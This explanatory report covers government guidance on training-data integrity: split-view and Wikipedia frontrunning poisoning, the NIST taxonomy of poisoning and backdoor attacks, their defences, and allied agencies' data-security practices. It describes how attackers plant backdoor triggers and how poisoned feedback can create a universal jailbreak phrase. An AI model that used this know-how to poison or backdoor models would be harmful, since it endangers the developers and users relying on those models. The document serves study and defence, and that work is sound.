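# Government security guidance and requirements on training-data integrity

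## What is training-data integrity, and why do governments treat it as a security matter?

Training-data integrity means that nobody has altered, added to or replaced an AI model's training data without authorisation, anywhere between the data's source and the training run. Integrity is an old idea in information security, but it matters in a new way for machine learning because a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following code that developers write. Someone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour without breaking into the developer's software.

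In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom made roughly this argument in joint guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They also pointed out that tampered data harms both the model trained on it and any model later built on that one.

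Much of what the agencies wrote about data from the web rests on one paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied what would happen next. This team, most of them at Google and ETH Zurich, asked whether an attacker could get bad data into a real dataset at all, a question that earlier research had mostly skipped. They found two ways to do it, one of which costs about $60.

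### How a model gets its training data

A developer trains a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous general collection of text or images, for instance by guessing the next word. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of data, chosen for a task or a style of answer. This data usually includes human feedback, in which people compare or grade the model's answers. Every stage adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so bad data can do harm at any stage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore ask for digital signatures on fine-tuning and feedback data as well as on pre-training data.

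The pre-training collection is the hard one to guard, simply because of its size. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff could read that much. Developers therefore lean on sources that somebody else has looked over, or that nobody has:

- A web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it meets. Common Crawl, a public one, runs to petabytes.
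- A snapshot of a site that volunteers write, above all Wikipedia. The English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model.
- A published list of web addresses. LAION-5B pairs five billion image addresses with captions, and a developer who wants the pictures has to fetch them from the original sites.
- A licensed set, which a publisher or data vendor hands over under a contract. Here the developer at least knows whom to ask when something looks wrong.

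Maintainers publish some image datasets as lists of web addresses because several hundred terabytes of images cost a lot to store, and because redistributing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. As a result, the content at those addresses can change while the list stays the same.

### What integrity is and is not

The US intelligence community defines data security as protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Unauthorized discovery and access violate confidentiality, while unauthorized modification violates integrity. A thief who copies a company's training set violates its confidentiality but not its integrity, because the original data is unchanged.

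Integrity is also different from accuracy. Data can have integrity and still be wrong, as when a developer trains on an unaltered Wikipedia article that contains an honest mistake. An intruder who adds a true sentence to the training set compromises its integrity without making it less accurate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, draws a similar boundary by excluding flaws, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an attacker.

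The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners define training-data integrity more broadly. Their guidance on data security also covers accidental duplicates, statistical bias and data drift, which is the gradual departure of real-world inputs from the training data. Their rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests tampering. This may work for crude sabotage, but it is not much help against an attacker who wants the model to behave normally nearly all the time.

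Training data has integrity if it is what the developer thinks it is, which is a separate question from whether copyright allows the developer to use it. The two are related in practice, since copyright is one reason to publish a dataset as a list of addresses instead of files.

A handful of terms recur in nearly every official document on the subject:

- Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Someone swaps a thousand pictures with "apple" in their captions for one unrelated photograph, and the model learns to label that photograph an apple.
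- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. A coding assistant might write sound code until a certain odd comment appears in the file, and then write code with a security hole.
- Provenance is a record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. A log might show that a developer took a photograph from a museum's website in March and cropped it in April.
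- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Alter one pixel of an image and its SHA-256 hash, the most common kind, comes out completely different.
- A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who approved a file and that it has not changed since. A hospital can sign a set of X-rays, and a developer can then check that these are the files the hospital released.
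- An attestation is a formal statement by a supplier that its data or model meets stated conditions. A data vendor might certify in writing that it knows of no compromised material in the set it is selling.

Hashes and signatures show that a file has not changed, but they cannot show that it was harmless in the first place, which matters a good deal for data from the open web.

### Split-view poisoning

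The $60 attack works on published lists of addresses, and it needs no hacking in the usual sense.

1. A maintainer crawls the web and publishes a list of image addresses with their captions.
2. The owner of one of the listed sites stops paying for its domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. An attacker, who can read the list like anyone else, buys the domain and puts a different image at the listed address.
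4. A developer downloads the dataset, receives the attacker's image with the old caption, and trains on it.

The attack is called "split-view" because the developer sees different content at that address from what the maintainer saw. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add new addresses, but does not need to guess when anyone will download, because the domain's owner controls every later download from it.

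Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this was possible in ten image datasets published between 2010 and 2022. They used two data centres to look up every domain name in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They checked which expired names a registrar was selling, and at what price. The table gives their results for five of the ten datasets.

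| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
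| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released while the researchers were writing the paper. They checked it on the day of release and found that $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of its images, because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to build the list and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

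A smaller share, 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, costs about $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images from LAION-400M or 75,000 from COYO-700M, and earlier experiments had succeeded with 0.01% of the data or less.

Those experiments had let the attacker choose the captions too, so the team ran its own test on a private copy of LAION-400M, changing only the images. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained an image-recognition model on the result. They tried to make the model mislabel a particular picture, which worked for 60% of the targets, and to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, which worked for 90%. These figures are rough because the test used ten targets for each goal and a single training run, but they show that an attacker can poison a model by controlling only the images.

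Poisoned images would have no effect if developers were all reusing copies from years ago. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images, the team bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every image request with a "not found" error and logged the traffic. Using a strict filter to separate dataset downloads from ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

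The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, which was cheap and open to anyone. As far as they could tell, nobody had. In CC-3M, where they had the original images for comparison, one domain had a new owner and new images, but the owner was a speculator serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

### Frontrunning poisoning

The second attack suits an attacker who can control a page for only a few minutes. Anyone can vandalise Wikipedia, but editors usually undo the damage quickly. Developers, however, train on snapshots of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A bad edit that is on the page when Wikipedia copies it stays in that snapshot even if editors later revert it, so the attacker only has to know when the page will be copied.

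Carlini and colleagues found that this was easy to predict. Several programs work through the English Wikipedia in parallel, each taking its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole job lasts nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind the site, publishes the start time, and the pace hardly varies from one snapshot to the next. The prediction for a given article is therefore

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*′₀)

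where *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot, *t*′₀ the start of the previous one, and *t*′ the moment when the previous one reached the article. If the last snapshot got to an article six hours in, the next will get there after about six hours too. Wikipedia does not publish *t*′, but it does publish the time of every edit, and the team could narrow *t*′ down by checking which edits had made it into the old snapshot and which had just missed it. Adding up the errors, they judged that an attacker could land within about an hour of the right moment.

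The calculation also depends on how long a bad edit survives. For ethical reasons, the team studied 18 months of Wikipedia's history instead of making their own edits. They identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments and found that about 32% of them had taken more than an hour.

An edit fails if it arrives after the snapshot or if someone reverts it before the snapshot. The team estimated the chance that an edit to each article would avoid both, averaged this over all articles, and compared the results for different safety margins. The highest average chance was 6.5%.

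People often cite the well-known 6.5% figure without its assumptions. Some of them raise the estimate. The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive addresses, and it sets the safety margin with hindsight. Others lower the estimate, because the calculation allows the attacker only one try per article and uses the timing estimates least favorable to the attacker. The paper states that a real attacker would probably not reach 6.5%.

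The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit gets through, so an attacker would have to edit every article in the encyclopaedia to poison 6.5% of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners leave out the conditions and overstate the finding when they write that malicious actors could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia".

A one-in-fifteen chance per edit is enough for an attacker who is interested in a few dozen articles and willing to try again at the next snapshot. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

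### What the dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets before they published. For datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, the remedy was to store a hash of each image when the list is made and have the download program discard any image that no longer matches. Six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images, namely CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also wrote a hash check for img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

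The check is optional because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, and any such change breaks the hash. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who requires the check loses almost two thirds of the surviving data, nearly all of it harmless. According to the team, LAION's maintainers made hashes optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

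Publishing hashes also does not ensure that anyone uses them. Two of the old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes before the study began. For each dataset, the team examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could verify the hashes.

Less seems to have changed at Wikipedia. The team suggested snapshotting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots. After the paper's first version, three more large datasets were released without hashes.

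The paper's academic reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and were told that this describes every large dataset of the past decade. That reply is slightly overstated, but it largely explains why governments took an interest. If people leave an existing defence switched off because of its drawbacks, a recommendation or rule could get them to use it. Raw web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original copy to hash.

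### The agencies, and the four kinds of measure

Three American agencies matter most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops standards, test methods and technical guidelines. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

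The NSA's centre and CISA wrote the 2025 joint guidance with the FBI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the National Cyber Security Centres of the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The three allied centres are all part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies. NIST's taxonomy also has a co-author from Britain's AI Security Institute.

What these bodies publish is mostly advice, and advice is only one of four kinds of measure that governments use here.

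Voluntary guidance tells organisations what they ought to do, and it becomes binding only if somebody with authority over them adopts it. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, states in a footnote that it has no legal force. A technical standard sets out requirements detailed enough to test against, and it binds once a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. A purchasing condition is a term that a government puts in its contracts, and it binds the suppliers who sign them. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope, usually with penalties that a regulator or court can impose.

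Advice can become a binding requirement without any change in wording. A sentence first published as guidance can later be written into a contract, and a supplier that doesn't follow it can then be in breach.

### The change of name to "super intelligence"

Recent American documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where readers would expect "AI". The change dates from President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). That June, the president still wrote "AI" in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* when he warned that advanced capabilities raised new national security considerations.

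The lawyer Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order requires federal agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes. They need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose wording for Congress, including a possible federal definition of the new term.

For now, the meaning has not changed. The order's definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This is confusing because "superintelligence" (SI) in the industry usually means a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds, while in a federal document it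 can mean a program that sorts loan applications.

NIST's long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and staff last edited it the day after the order. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its attack taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. The title is the same as in 2025, but the text refers to "SI systems" and the number has changed from NIST AI 100-2 to NIST SP 2400-102, so a search under the old number may well miss it.

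Other departments have been less thorough. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a "Super Intelligence" initiative and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", so federal and California rules may now use different terms for the same model.

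## What does the NIST taxonomy say about poisoned training data?

NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning went through several numbers and editions before the switch to "SI". It names the ways to poison training data, gives each a code, and lists the known defences, openly describing their weaknesses. The section on poisoning does not give developers a defence they can rely on.

### The editions since 2019

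NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released the first version of the taxonomy, draft NISTIR 8269, in October 2019. It never got past the draft stage, and in March 2023 Oprea and Vassilev replaced it with a new draft. NIST took comments on the new draft until the end of September, according to *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing 'adversarial machine learning'* (Mitchell, 2023). The final text is numbered AI 100-2 E2023, but NIST approved it on 2 January 2024, so the same edition appears under both years.

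NIST published the next edition, E2025, in March 2025. It rewrote the part on generative AI and added an index that gives every attack a code, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning.

In its announcement, NIST says the November 2026 draft edition focuses on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The draft has a second index for those attacks alone. E2025 is the edition to cite until NIST finalises the draft.

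### How NIST classifies an attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes two types of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. The taxonomy divides the life cycle into training and deployment, and defines poisoning as an attack that happens during training. An attacker may want to make the system useless (an availability breakdown), make it give the wrong answers that the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or extract secrets from it (a privacy compromise). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the limits the owner has put on the system.

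In the NIST taxonomy, "integrity" describes the model's behaviour, whereas training-data integrity is a property of the data. If someone poisons a spam filter's training data until nobody can use the filter, they have violated the integrity of that data, but NIST classifies the attack under availability.

For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code; the ability to query the model; and a "label limit". Unlike the other five, the label limit is a restriction, meaning that the attacker can't choose the labels on the poisoned examples. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) through grey-box to black-box (little or nothing).

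In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the images there. Under the NIST taxonomy, this is a training-stage attack, and the target may be an image classifier or an image generator. If the attacker wants one particular picture to get the wrong label, the attack is an integrity violation. The attacker controls some training data but cannot edit the captions, so the label limit applies. The attack is probably grey-box, since anyone can read the list of addresses but only the developer knows the training settings.

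Five of the codes concern poisoned data. The table gives the goals under which the index lists each of them.

| Code | Name in the index | Goal, predictive AI | Goal, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label poisoning | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| NISTAML.021 | Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | Not listed |
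| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Integrity |

### Availability poisoning and clean labels

Availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) makes the model worse for everybody. One of the earliest examples is a 2008 attack on spam filters. The attacker gets the filter to train on spam that contains long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks so many legitimate messages that it becomes unusable. Label flipping is a cruder method in which the attacker mislabels training examples, but it may require mislabeling a large share of the dataset.

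A developer who tracks the model's accuracy will usually notice damage on that scale, but only after paying for the training run. The NIST taxonomy therefore lists two ways to prevent the damage during training.

Sanitisation means finding the poisoned examples and removing them before training. In one early method, the developer tests each example and discards it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. That is feasible for a spam filter but not for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Later methods need less computation and look for outliers or odd clusters. These methods all assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones, which an attacker can try to prevent. Vassilev (2025) says in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, his slides for a 2025 forum, that it is impossible to tell the two kinds of data apart where they overlap.

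Robust training changes the training method rather than the data, so that a few bad examples have less influence. A developer can train several models and combine their predictions by vote, ignore the examples that fit worst, or add random noise during training, which gives some protection against flipped labels.

In a clean-label attack (NISTAML.012), the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues call this a realistic assumption. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects suspicious software, but antivirus programs decide whether to label it "malicious" or "harmless". The taxonomy includes an incident from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which someone exploited this arrangement by submitting many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family. As a result, VirusTotal,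 a widely used malware-scanning service, misclassified that family.

### Targeted poisoning

Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding several mislabeled examples. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the clean-label version, in which the attacker alters the examples rather than their labels, typically by making small changes to images. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had tested nearly all of these techniques only on image datasets.

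Subpopulation poisoning is a broader variant that targets a group of similar inputs. For example, an attacker might want a loan model to misjudge applicants of a certain age in a certain region. The attack also works on text and on tables of records, where the attacker only has to flip labels. It requires little knowledge of the model. Larger groups require more poisoned examples, so smaller groups are easier to attack.

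Jagielski and colleagues proved an impossibility result for subpopulation attacks. Vassilev and colleagues summarise it in one sentence that leaves out the conditions of the proof, so it is safer to conclude that no general defence exists than that every attack must succeed. The intuition is roughly that if someone adds consistent false records about a small group, the dataset looks just like an honest one from a world in which those records are true. An algorithm that sees only the dataset cannot distinguish the two.

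Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and much of what they suggest is ordinary security. Developers can restrict who may change the data, validate it, and use provenance records and integrity attestations. These measures avoid the impossibility result in a sense, because they use information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied a record and when. They don't protect against an authorized contributor who deliberately submits a false record.

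The NIST taxonomy also suggests differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example, including a poisoned one, can affect the model. However, the protection weakens as the attacker adds more poisoned examples, and the model may be less accurate.

### Backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues trace backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) to 2017, when Gu and colleagues built an attack called BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition, so a person could wear the trigger in front of a camera.

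Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require the attacker to control both some of the training data and the input that later triggers the hidden behaviour. The advantage for the attacker is that the model behaves normally on ordinary tests, so tracking its accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

In a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), the attacker cannot change the labels and usually needs more poisoned examples. Severi and colleagues attacked malware detectors this way, using tools that explain a model's decisions to pick a small trigger, which they planted in harmless programs. The detector learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless program, so malware that contained it could go undetected. The attack worked on several kinds of model and on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

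Vassilev and colleagues describe more defences against backdoors than against any other kind of poisoning, and each has a stated weakness.

Sanitisation works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Severi and colleagues found that two of the best-known sanitisation methods did not work against their clean-label backdoors.

In trigger reconstruction, the defender takes the finished model and searches for a pattern that reliably makes it assign inputs to one class, since such a pattern is probably the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger always looks the same and sits in the same place, but attackers have since learned to move it, spread it over the whole image or vary it with the input.

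Model inspection means examining a trained model for signs of poisoning. In one method, the defender trains a second model to tell clean models from poisoned ones, which requires thousands of small practice models as examples. A defender who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining the model, fine-tuning it or deleting parts of it. Some attackers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning of the model's last few layers.

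There is also a theoretical problem. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a defender cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Suppose that every photograph of a boat in a dataset also shows water. A model may learn to associate water with the label "boat", even though nobody planted that pattern. If an attacker adds photographs with a yellow square and the label "boat", the model learns to associate the square with "boat" in the same way. From the data alone, both are patterns that go with a label. A person can see that the square is suspicious only because they know something about boats.

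The same researchers got around this problem by also assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which lets an algorithm find and remove the examples responsible. That assumption is reasonable for a crude attack, but a careful attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to design a backdoor that isn't the strongest feature.

Finally, once someone catches a model misbehaving, the developer can use poison forensics to trace the behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. This works only if the developer still has the data. A provenance record would then show where the bad examples came from.

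### A defence that comes with a proof

Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack proofs comparable to those in much of modern cryptography, which show that a system is secure under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and the next attack may break them. In GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, Vassilev says, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

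Certified defences are a partial exception. They come with a proof that a given answer will stay the same as long as the attacker has poisoned no more than a certain number of examples. The easiest to follow is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention only in passing. Here is how it works, with made-up numbers:

1. The developer divides the training documents into 100 slices. The content of a document alone decides which slice it goes into, so a new document does not move any of the others.
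2. The developer trains 100 models, one on each slice.
3. All 100 models answer a question, and the most common answer wins. Say 70 models label a file "harmless", 20 label it "malicious" and 10 label it "unknown".
4. A poisoned document lands in one slice, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up.

With *k* poisoned documents, the winner has at least 70 − *k* votes and the runner-up has at most 20 + *k*. If *k* is 24, the count is 46 to 44 and the answer stands. If *k* is 25, it is 45 all. In general, an answer with *a* votes against *b* for the runner-up survives as long as

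*k* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

This proof is attractive because the developer does not need to know what the poison looks like. The impossibility results are not an obstacle, because the defence limits how far each bad document's influence can spread without trying to find the documents.

But even if all 100 models agree, the guarantee covers at most 49 poisoned documents. The split-view experiment on LAION-400M used 1,000 replaced images for each target. To guarantee an answer against that many, a developer would need at least 2,001 models that all agree, each trained on about 0.05% of the data.

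This is one reason the method does not carry over to frontier models, the most capable general models. Much of their ability comes from the amount of training data. If a developer divided 11 trillion tokens into 100 slices, each model would get only 110 billion, and combining 100 weak models does not produce a strong one. A developer could try to avoid this by fine-tuning 100 copies of one large model on separate slices, but any poison in the large model's own training data would then reach every copy, and the proof would no longer cover it.

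Voting also works poorly for a chatbot. A malware detector picks from a short list of labels, so its votes are easy to count. If 100 models each write a paragraph, they will produce 100 different paragraphs. The models could vote on one word at a time, but the developer would have to run all 100 models for every word, and the proof would cover each word separately instead of the whole answer. Deep Partition Aggregation makes sense for a small classifier with a lot of data and a short list of possible answers.

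### Large models and data from the web

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues mostly refer the reader back to the defences for predictive AI. But they also say that researchers designed most backdoor defences for one type of image classifier and for triggers that never change. These defences may not work as well for language models, where the trigger could be any phrase and appear anywhere in the input.

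The risk also extends beyond the pre-training data. Developers often collect fine-tuning examples and human feedback from large numbers of people, any of whom might be hostile. An attacker who poisons the feedback can plant a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, so that anyone who types it gets past the model's safety limits. Vassilev estimates that an attacker can cause failures by poisoning about 0.001% of the data. That would be 110 million tokens in a corpus of 11 trillion, which is still a lot of text to plant.

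For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, the most concrete advice is to check downloads against the publisher's hashes, a step that LAION's maintainers made optional. Vassilev and colleagues call this check basic. In his slides, Vassilev adds digital certificates "when possible", which would also show who published the list. For poisoned data that was already in the dataset when the publisher made the hashes, Vassilev and colleagues suggest filtering, but warn that finding such data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

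Vassilev also explains that the problem will persist. Few organisations own all the data they need to train a model, so no single party can secure it.

Many developers start from somebody else's model instead of collecting their own pre-training data, so they inherit the effects of whatever was in that model's data. NIST has a separate code for poisoned models from a supplier, NISTAML.051, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Vassilev recommends scanning a downloaded model before use, but calls it "meaningless" to scan a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. These statements are compatible because a scanner can look for the hidden code that some file formats can run when a program opens them, while a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, like the rest of the model's weights.

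Vassilev and colleagues' best advice for large models may be to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system and design the application so that bad output can do little harm. This does not protect the integrity of the training data, but it is the only measure on their list that still helps when the others have failed.

The taxonomy is not entirely consistent about how likely poisoning is. Vassilev and colleagues write that it is difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process, but elsewhere they accept that someone with little money could control part of a public dataset. The three real cases they describe are older and simpler: Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; a flood of millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and the VirusTotal incident. In all three, the model kept learning from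 new data after its release, so the attackers could send it poisoned data directly, without having to guess what a developer would later download.

### What NIST leaves open, and what the codes are good for

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or society should accept, because they consider it "highly contextual". They also don't say how many suspicious examples are too many, or how often a developer should check a hash. None of the document's guidance is binding on developers.

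A footnote says the taxonomy has no legal force and creates no legal defence, so a company whose poisoned model caused harm could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the advice. The taxonomy contains no requirements to test against, although Vassilev calls it a "foundational standard" in his slides.

Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the computers that an AI system runs on to conventional cybersecurity. If an intruder steals a password and replaces files in a developer's storage, the result is data poisoning, but the developer needs other guidance for the break-in itself. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), who work at Cisco, object that the taxonomy and similar frameworks each cover only part of the risk. Cisco also employed two of the six people who wrote the taxonomy's 2025 edition.

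NIST does provide a common set of names, which people in this field need. SecurityWeek's report on the first final edition swapped the definitions of predictive and generative AI. "Poisoning" is just as easy to misuse, since it can refer to a ruined spam filter, one mislabelled photograph or a hidden trigger. A defence against one of these may be useless against another.

The codes let people specify which type of attack they mean. A buyer can ask a vendor what it does about NISTAML.023 and reject an answer that covers only NISTAML.013. Companies can also report the same kind of incident under the same code. Vassilev expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance, and the allied cyber agencies already cite the codes in their guidance.

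The codes are still somewhat inconsistent. In the index for predictive AI, NISTAML.013 covers only availability attacks, but in the index for generative AI it also covers integrity attacks. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, although the text describes poisoned data that creates a jailbreak. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the first page of the index, which it plans to fix in a later version. A contract that cites one of these codes should also name the edition.

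## What do US and allied cyber agencies tell organisations to do?

NIST names the attacks on training data but mostly leaves the choice of precautions to the reader, while national cyber agencies have published lists of precautions to take. The two most important documents are "AI Data Security", which six agencies from four countries released on 22 May 2025, and a guide to AI supply chains that Australia published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with seven partner agencies. Both are voluntary. They overlap a good deal but are slightly inconsistent in a couple of places.

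### Whom "AI Data Security" is for

When the NSA (2025) announced "AI Data Security", it specifically encouraged the Department of Defense, owners of national security systems and the defence industry to adopt the document's practices. The stated audience also includes civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Most of these organisations use AI but do not build large models. They may fine-tune a model on their own records, or just buy one. They therefore cannot act on some of the advice. A defence contractor, for example, cannot change how Wikipedia takes its snapshots. Several passages are relevant mainly to dataset publishers or developers of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses), and the agencies have no particular authority over either group.

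The agencies sort the risks by NIST's six stages of an AI system's life, from planning to operation. Data suppliers pose risks at all six stages, while deliberate tampering is a risk from the second stage onward, when the organisation collects its data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say that new data and user feedback need the same protection as the original training data if they go back into the model. This advice would have applied to Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016.

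### The ten practices

The core of the document is a list of ten practices. In short form, the agencies tell organisations to:

1. Use reliable sources, and keep a provenance record of where data came from and how it moved through the system.
2. Check hashes to make sure that nobody has altered data in storage or on its way somewhere.
3. Sign the original data digitally, and sign every later revision.
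4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, such as secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and limit who has access to it.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep data on storage devices that meet a federal cryptography standard.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing real names with invented ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing them or throwing them away.
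10. Keep repeating the risk assessment.

Most of this is ordinary data security. Practices 6 to 9 mainly keep data secret, and a company could follow all four and still train on poisoned data. Encryption in transit does help somewhat with integrity, because it stops an intruder from swapping files on their way to the developer, a route that Carlini and colleagues left out of their study. But it doesn't help when a domain expires, because the new owner can also set up an encrypted connection and send the developer the wrong picture over it.

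The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly argues that many risks to AI data are risks to any data, and that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption can handle them. According to the report, poisoned training data is one of at least two exceptions, because it calls for a kind of filtering that those standards don't cover well.

### How a signed, append-only record works

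The first three practices bear most directly on integrity. The agencies quote the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which combines trust based on where data came from with assurance that nobody has changed it unexpectedly. Hashes and signatures provide the assurance about changes, but evidence of the data's origin has to come from the provenance record.

The agencies want this record to be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot edit or remove them. They also want it signed, so that no single party can alter the data without anyone noticing. They don't explain how to build such a thing, but the usual method is to chain hashes together:

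*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the newest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash from the previous step, and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. If somebody edits entry 40 in a record of 1,000, the hash at step 40 changes, and so does every later hash. The final hash then no longer matches the one the organisation signed. To hide the edit, that person would need the signing key to sign a new final hash. If a second person or an outside party has kept a copy of the old final hash, they could still detect the edit by comparing the two.

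An entry usually contains the hash of a data file rather than the file itself. This keeps the record small and lets the organisation delete old files without breaking the chain, which is useful because the agencies accept that organisations will have to delete some older material.

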